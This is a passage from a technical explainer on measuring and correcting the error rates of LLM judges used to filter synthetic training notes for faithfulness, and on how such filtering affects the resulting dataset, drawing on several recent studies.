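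The judge's mistakes could also explain the pattern. If a judge wrongly rejects one sentence, the strict score drops from 1 to 0, while the average barely changes. Many such mistakes could therefore make the average look better than the strict score, even if raters applied the strict rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the judge's error rate on sentences stays below a limit that depends on the benchmark. The proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction.

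On AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5%. The judges' estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but the upper ends of their 95% intervals were 22% to 26%, so judge errors could explain the result. On AggreFact-Other, the limit is 32%, and three of the five intervals also crossed it. DiverSumm and HaluEval have no such limit. However, HaluEval's "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries, and its unfaithful ones are altered versions of them. Its labels seem to come from how the dataset was built, so they are weak evidence of how raters read.

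Another problem with AggreFact-Other is that, for two of the judges, its labels correlated best with a rule that passes a summary if even one of its sentences is faithful. No rater would knowingly apply that rule, and the benchmark's many sentence fragments may have distorted the comparison.

The manual audit is more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. They checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

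| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Excluding HaluEval, the reviewers, who were the study's own authors, confirmed 37 of 51 flagged sentences. They did not see the judges' verdicts, but they labelled only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they could have guessed the verdicts.

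Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison within sentences, using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence. The average of the claim verdicts correlated better with the human label in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. All five judges flagged a claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled "faithful" in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The manual check described earlier confirmed about half of the flags it covered, which suggests that roughly one "faithful" sentence in twenty contains an error that all five judges flagged. One such sentence gave the wrong number for a city resolution, and another described a proposal to provide land for housing as a settled plan.

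Some texts that human raters label "faithful" therefore contain errors. It is less certain that this happens because raters average over sentences, since they could also miss a wrong number in a long text.

### How agreement can reward a lenient judge

If human raters miss small errors, a judge that also misses them will agree with the raters more often. In a set of 100 notes, for example, 70 might be fully supported, 10 might have one unsupported claim that the raters missed, and 20 might have errors that the raters caught.

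| | Accepts | Agreement with human labels | True false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | The 70 supported notes | 90% | 0% |
| Lenient judge | Those 70 and the 10 with a missed error | 100% | 10 of 30, or 33% |

A builder who picks the judge that agrees most with the human raters would choose the lenient one, although the strict one makes no mistakes. The strict judge would also appear to have a false rejection rate of 12.5%, because it rejected ten of the 80 notes that people had passed. Using these labels to set a threshold would also favor leniency, since a low threshold lets through the notes that people wrongly passed.

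The remedy is to have raters label each claim separately and have a program mark the note unsupported if any claim fails. Raters then don't have to form an overall impression of the note. This takes longer, so it may be worth labelling fewer notes.

### When people sided with the models

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked people to reconsider existing labels. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first checked two sets of human-labelled news summaries, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two people then reviewed all 41 from QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 from SummEval. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

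| Disagreement with the original label | QAGS-C: sided with the models | SummEval: sided with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models found an error that the label did not record | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models found no error, but the label recorded one | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Only Gemini disagreed with the label | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the label | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

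The reviewers changed 100 labels, 72 of them from faithful to unfaithful. This fits the idea that the original raters missed errors more often than they marked errors that weren't there. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

However, the method favoured the models. The reviewers, two of the study's authors, saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations before deciding. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive reason may have swayed the reviewers, who also used their own definitions of an unsupported statement. When the reviewers could not agree, the decision went to a vote of five labels, two of which came from the models being tested.

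The reviewers also saw only disputed summaries. If the models and the original raters had missed the same error, nobody looked at it again, and the models were still counted as correct. More than 80% of the summaries in each set were never reviewed, so the new accuracy figures are probably too high.

A builder can use a model to find mistakes in human labels by having reviewers recheck the notes where the model and the human label disagree. These notes should be mixed with a random sample of notes where they agree, and the reviewers should see only each note and its source passage. Reviewing the notes where they agree shows how often people and models miss the same error.

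### Recovering the true share of supported notes

Once a builder has measured both error rates, the judge's acceptance rate on a large batch can reveal how many of the notes are really supported. Let s be the true share of supported notes, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The judge accepts most of the supported notes and some of the unsupported ones:

acceptance rate = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

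Solving for s gives

s = (acceptance rate − a) ÷ (1 − r − a)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Statisticians usually write it with sensitivity (1 − r, here 0.95) and specificity (1 − a, here 0.80). In the running example, the judge accepts 80% of the notes, so

s = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.80

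The correction changes nothing here because the judge happens to reject as many supported notes as it accepts unsupported ones, 400 of each. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that these errors balance only when s equals a ÷ (a + r). The acceptance rate is higher than the true share of supported notes when s is below that value, and lower when s is above it.

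Suppose the same judge accepts only 65% of a new batch. The correction gives (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, so 40% of the new notes are unsupported. Among the notes the judge accepts, the unsupported share is 0.40 × 0.20 ÷ 0.65, or about 12%, compared with 5% in the first batch. The builder can calculate this without labelling any new notes, if the judge's error rates have not changed. But the correction doesn't identify which of the accepted notes are unsupported.

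### How precise the correction is

The corrected share is uncertain because the acceptance rate and both error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty. If n is the number of notes judged, and people have labelled m₀ unsupported notes and m₁ supported ones to measure the error rates, then approximately

variance of s = [q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − s)² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₀ + s² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (1 − r − a)²

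where q is the acceptance rate. Their published interval also makes small adjustments for limited samples. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw acceptance rate almost always missed it.

In the running example, with 10,000 judged notes and labels for 100 unsupported and 400 supported notes, the formula gives 80% plus or minus 3.3 points. If the builder ignored the judge and treated the same 500 labels as a random sample, the estimate would be 80% plus or minus 3.5 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrow the margin by only 0.2 points.

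Choi and colleagues found that judges often do worse than this. For 56 pairings of a judge with a model that answered exam questions, they tested whether measuring the judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. It took fewer in only six pairings, and in none on a second exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

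Choi and colleagues did not count the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. Including it would make the judge look even less useful. The correction helps mainly when a builder can reuse the error rates on later batches, or when the judge is very good.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by Youden's J, 1 − r − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported notes equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies errors in the estimates.

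GPT-5's error rates in the VeriGray test give a J of 0.65, so a one-point error in the measured acceptance rate shifts the corrected share by about 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 79% of unfaithful sentences in the same test, so its J was about 0.2 and the same error would shift the corrected share by five points. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the judge in the running example accepted 15% of a batch, the corrected share would be −7%, which would mean that the error rates are wrong for that batch or that chance has distorted one of the estimates.

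Prediction-powered inference avoids the division by subtracting the average difference between the judge and people, measured on a random sample of the notes, from the judge's overall acceptance rate. If the judge accepts 65% of a batch, and on the sample it accepts 66% and people accept 61%, the estimate is 65% − 5% = 60%. An improved version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when the judge is weak.

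Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better reply, with people's votes available for 10% of the comparisons, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about three times as wide, at 76 to 96 percentage points, and so gave almost no information.

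Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, because it still works when the labelled notes come from a batch with a different base rate. In their simulations, the other corrections became biased as soon as the share of correct answers differed between the labelled set and the new one. PPI++ is therefore better when people have labelled a random sample of the batch being evaluated, while Rogan-Gladen suits a new batch without labels, provided J is high and the judge's error rates are the same as in the labelled batch.

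### Error rates measured on other notes

That last condition often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. These are the differences that each method estimated:

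| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying one set of error rates to both models made the raw verdicts' error much worse, yet the interval was narrow. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, and it overstated the size. A builder who changes the writing model but keeps the old error rates could run into the same problem. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each writing model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

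The prompt given to the writing model may also matter. In Crayton's balanced sample, the program wrongly flagged between 2.6% (1 of 38) and 33.3% (7 of 21) of the acceptable replies, depending on how the user had asked the question. The overall F1 of 0.916 doesn't show this variation. But these counts are small, and the difference was not statistically significant. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 acceptable replies for each.

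Few builders will label that many notes after every change. Labeling a sample of kept notes from the new batch is often enough, because it measures contamination directly, without relying on the judge's old error rates. If 15 of 300 kept notes from the first batch were unsupported and 36 of 300 from the new batch are, contamination has risen from 5% to 12%, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The builder then also needs to label a sample of rejected notes to find out whether the writing model is making more errors or the judge is missing more of them.

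## What filtering does to the finished dataset

The filter in the running example keeps 400 unsupported notes and discards 400 supported ones. If people read the notes one at a time, each unsupported note can mislead someone. If the notes are training data for another model, some errors may do little harm because the model also learns from thousands of correct notes.

### When correct examples outnumber wrong ones

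Models that train on other models' output can get worse, an effect known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved when filtering prevents this in a simple case. A model sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A filter keeps correctly labelled examples with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ, and a new classifier trains on the examples that remain. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the correct rule if

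p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ ÷ φ)

If p is above this limit, it learns the exact opposite of the correct rule.

The condition only requires correct examples to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Of all the examples, the filter keeps a share (1 − p) × φ that are correct and a share p × ψ that are wrong. Requiring the first share to be larger and solving for p gives the formula.

For a support filter, φ is the share of supported notes it keeps and ψ is the false acceptance rate. The table shows the formula's results for several filters, using the error rates of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 on the VeriGray test.

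| Filter | Correct examples kept (φ) | Wrong examples kept (ψ) | Limit on the raw error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.5% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| Running example | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most writing models would stay within the running example's limit. In the training data for *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote unfaithful summaries 17% to 30% of the time, depending on the dataset. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B did so 64% to 83% of the time. At a raw error rate of 64%, the running example's filter would leave 27% contamination, and the theorem would still predict a perfect classifier.

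### Errors that other notes can't outvote

The theorem doesn't justify a careless filter for notes. Its examples all teach one rule with two possible outcomes, so the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Notes teach many separate facts. If nine notes give the Eiffel Tower's height as 300 metres and one gives 200, a model can still learn the right height. But if only one note covers the tower's 20-year permit, and it wrongly says that the tower took 20 years to build, no number of notes on other subjects will correct the error.

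A writing model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it misreads 60% of the passages about permits, and the judge accepts 90% of the resulting wrong notes and 95% of the correct ones. About 59% of the permit notes that remain are then wrong. If permits are a rare subject, the share of wrong notes in the whole dataset could still be 5%.

Real datasets are also limited in size. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that adding more examples selected by an imperfect filter improved the classifier up to a point, then made it worse.

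### Llama-2 as the selector of its own summaries

Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 38,000 articles with professionally written summaries, 12.5% of a set of 307,000, and then had it summarise all 307,000. They selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries and trained a new copy of Llama-2-7B on them. They measured performance on 11,500 test articles with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with the professional one.

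| Selection method | Summaries kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Worse than the original writer with the same amount of data, nearly equal with more |
| Professional summary as the reference | Those sharing the most words with it | Better than the original writer at every selection rate |
| Llama-3-8B | Those most predictable to Llama-3 | About the same as random selection |
| Llama-2-7B | Those most predictable to the writer itself | Better than the original writer |

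When the generated summaries were judged against the professional ones, the best 12.5% trained a better model than all 307,000 professional summaries did. Llama-2 selected better training data from its own output than Llama-3 did, although Llama-3 was the better summariser. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from.

This is weak evidence for self-filtering, because both models measured only how predictable the summary's wording was, not whether the article supported it. ROUGE-1 is also a poor test of support, for the same reason as the similarity score in the CuratorKIT study. A preference for predictable text could therefore help with training and still let unsupported notes through, as the research on self-preference suggests. The experiment does show that a stronger writing model isn't always a better selector.

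### When a stricter filter teaches less

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied this with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. A model estimates the weights from real data, then generates answers to new questions with some random noise added. A perfect checker accepts an answer if it is within a distance δ of the truth, and the model retrains on the accepted answers:

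accept if |model's error on the question + random noise| ≤ δ

In an invented example with δ = 1, the model is exactly right on question A and overestimates the answer to question B by 4. Without noise, the checker accepts every answer to A and none to B, so retraining teaches the model nothing new. With noise that has a standard deviation of 4, the checker accepts about 20% of the answers to A and 12% of those to B. In the accepted answers to B, the noise happened to cancel the model's error, so retraining on them can correct that error.

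Sheen and Zhou found that an intermediate amount of noise worked best. With too little, the checker favours questions that the model already answers well, and tightening the threshold does little to improve the model. The retrained model's errors grow again when there is too much noise.

Tightening the threshold can also make the model worse if retraining changes only some of its weights, as many cheap methods of adapting language models do. Suppose that retraining updates s of the d weights, that the model first learned from n real examples, and that it then generates m answers with noise of size σ. When δ is smaller than the model's typical error and the noise is larger than it, the part of the retrained model's error that depends on the random noise is roughly proportional to

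(s × σ ÷ m) × [δ + (d − s) ÷ (n × δ)]

A smaller δ reduces the first term in the square brackets because the accepted answers are more accurate. It increases the second because there are fewer accepted answers to average out the effect of the weights that stay fixed. The terms balance at δ = √((d − s) ÷ n). With 20 weights, 10 of them updated, and 2,000 real examples, as in one of the simulations, this value is about 0.07. If retraining updates every weight, the second term disappears and a stricter threshold helps.

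A stricter filter can also help when there are enough replacements for what it rejects. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. They used 12 million generated answers that a perfect checker had accepted. Tightening the checker's tolerance from 2% to 1% raised the model's accuracy, measured at a 2% tolerance, from 80.1% to 95.1%.

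Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to the sampling temperature and the threshold to a judge's strictness, though language models are far more complicated than linear regression. For notes, their analysis suggests checking which passages lose most of their notes and making several varied attempts at those. The extra attempts also give an imperfect judge more chances to accept an unsupported note, as the earlier example showed.

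### Training with unsupported statements left in

Training experiments give more direct evidence about filtering. The CuratorKIT study found only tiny gains, but Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) found much larger ones in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They had three models with about 7 billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms from memory, and split the texts into claims. MiniCheck, the trained support checker, then removed claims that a reference article didn't support. For comparison, they also selected claims at random, keeping the same number of claims under each method.

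Each model was trained on its own remaining claims and tested on new subjects. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's claims that the reference articles supported.

| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference articles | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's claims, kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's claims, kept if the article supported them | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
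| Model's claims, kept if the model seemed to believe them | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Across the three models and three subjects, the support filter raised the share of supported claims by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with random selection. But MiniCheck also scored the results, so part of the gain could come from the models learning to write claims that MiniCheck accepts.

The filter in the last row was a small classifier that predicted from a model's internal activations whether a claim was correct. It led to better models than the support filter in all nine comparisons, even though the training data it produced was less accurate. In one comparison the difference was only 0.1 points. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to guess, even when those facts are true. This would also explain why the reference articles did relatively badly.

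These models answered from memory, so the results don't show whether filtered notes teach a model to stay faithful to a passage it is given. For that purpose, removing true but unfamiliar facts could be a mistake. In a sample of about 100 claims from biographies, those that only the belief filter kept also tended to be simpler and less detailed than those that only the support filter kept.

The harm an unsupported statement does in training also depends on what the new model has to learn. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber studied models that turn text into lists of facts, such as "Alan Bean, birth date, March 15, 1932", in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024). Developers can create training data for such a model by having a language model write a text from a list of facts. If the language model adds another person's birth date, the text contains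 a fact missing from the list, and the new model learns to skip facts of that kind.

To imitate this, Rogulsky and colleagues deleted one fact from each list that had at least two and left the texts unchanged. This removed 28.1% of all facts, and the share of facts that the trained model found fell from 93.0% to 73.9%. When they instead had Llama 2 add information of other kinds to the texts, the share fell only to 91.0%. For two versions of a dataset of longer documents, the share was 68.8% with the more complete lists and 29.6% with the less complete ones, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

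Rogulsky and colleagues also tested an entailment model as a filter. On a set with equal numbers of clean and faulty texts, it accepted 94% of the clean ones and about 10% of the faulty ones (calculated from the published precision). They didn't train a model on the filtered texts, so we don't know how much of the lost performance this filter would restore.

### Details missing from rewritten clinical notes

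A support filter can't restore what the writing model left out. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much a model can leave out. The researchers had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes without a support filter, then checked a small sample from two of the models.

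In the table, precision is the share of facts in the rewritten note that the original supports. Recall is the share of facts in the original that the rewritten note supports. Long notes have more than 2,000 words, and each chunk has about 150.

| Writer and method | Precision | Recall | Facts per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sampled notes | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long notes | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
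| Llama 3.1 8B, by chunk | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral 7B, sampled notes | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 |
| Mistral 7B, long notes | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B, by chunk | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

Llama's precision was the same on long notes as on the whole sample, but it left out more than two thirds of the facts in the long ones. A filter that checks only support would not detect this loss. Rewriting the notes one chunk at a time recovered most of the missing facts but also introduced more unsupported ones. By rough calculation, it raised the number of supported facts in a long note from 91 to 258 and the number of unsupported ones from 10 to 39. Many of the new errors arose because the model lacked relevant context from another chunk.

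Gemini 2.5 split the notes into facts and labeled which were supported, so these figures include its mistakes. One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, reviewed sample errors. The most common error was misunderstanding the clinical context. The models also confused blood pressure with breathing rate, and made up names and dates where the real ones had been removed from the hospital records for privacy. No clinician compared the rewritten notes with the originals, and Liu and colleagues call the fact check exploratory.

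Filtering whole notes would undo much of the benefit of chunking, because requiring every claim to pass favours short notes. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, as in the earlier example, a fully supported note with 101 claims has a 13% chance of passing, and one with 297 has a 0.25% chance. A pipeline that produces long notes should therefore remove or repair individual claims, or check each chunk's note separately.

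Whether the missing details matter depends on the task. Liu and colleagues found that models using rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and patients' billing groups about as well as models using the originals. When models had to assign detailed diagnosis codes from a set of about 8,000, F1 scores were 4% to 10% lower with rewritten notes. Rewriting the notes in chunks recovered much of that loss.

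The rewritten notes were more useful as an addition to the originals. Adding Mistral's chunked notes to the human-written training notes raised diagnosis-coding F1 from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 rare codes, F1 rose from 0.036 to 0.104. Notes with some errors and omissions can still improve training, at least when the original notes and their correct codes remain in the dataset.

### Does filtering favour near-copies?

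Filtering could push the dataset towards near-copies of the source passages. A judge may wrongly reject more sound inferences and loose paraphrases than near-verbatim notes, which are easy to recognise as supported. None of the studies described here measured how closely supported notes followed their sources before and after filtering, but there is some indirect evidence.

Yehudai and colleagues scored models' answers with the same entailment model that they used as a filter. Flan-XL, which tends to give short answers taken almost directly from the passage, scored 88.7 on one set of questions without any training on their data and 75.5 after training on some of the filtered examples. But the training made its answers much more like the human reference answers, raising ROUGE-L from 10.5 to 28.2. The entailment model therefore gave its highest scores to near-copies. Those scores may be correct,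 because a near-copy usually is supported. They would distort the dataset only if the filter rejected supported notes with freer wording.

The expected distortion depends on the threshold. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 supported notes in the running example are close paraphrases and 2,000 are inferences, and that the judge rejects inferences more often. The totals in this invented example match the earlier threshold table.

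| Threshold | Paraphrases kept | Inferences kept | Supported notes kept | Inferences as a share of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 5,880 | 1,720 | 7,600 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 5,400 | 200 | 5,600 | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.7 the effect is small, but at 0.9 the filter removes nearly all the inferences. The contamination rate improves from 5.0% to 1.4%, but it doesn't measure this loss. A model trained on the more strictly filtered dataset might learn to copy passages and seldom draw conclusions from them.

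A builder can test whether the filter favours copying by using notes that people have already labelled. For each supported note, a program can calculate the share of its words that appear in the passage and the longest run of words it copies. If both are higher on average among the supported notes the judge kept than among those it rejected, the filter favours copying. The comparison has to exclude unsupported notes because they often contain words that are absent from the passage, so rejecting them would raise the average overlap even if the judge treated all supported notes alike.

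The same comparison works for other features, such as a note's length, its subject and the difficulty of its passage. If the filter removes too many notes of one kind, the builder can set a minimum number for each kind and generate more where needed. *FaithLens* (2025) selects examples for training a support checker by filtering for variety in the documents and claims, as well as for correct labels and useful explanations. Without the variety filter, too many of the remaining examples could cover the same tasks and errors.
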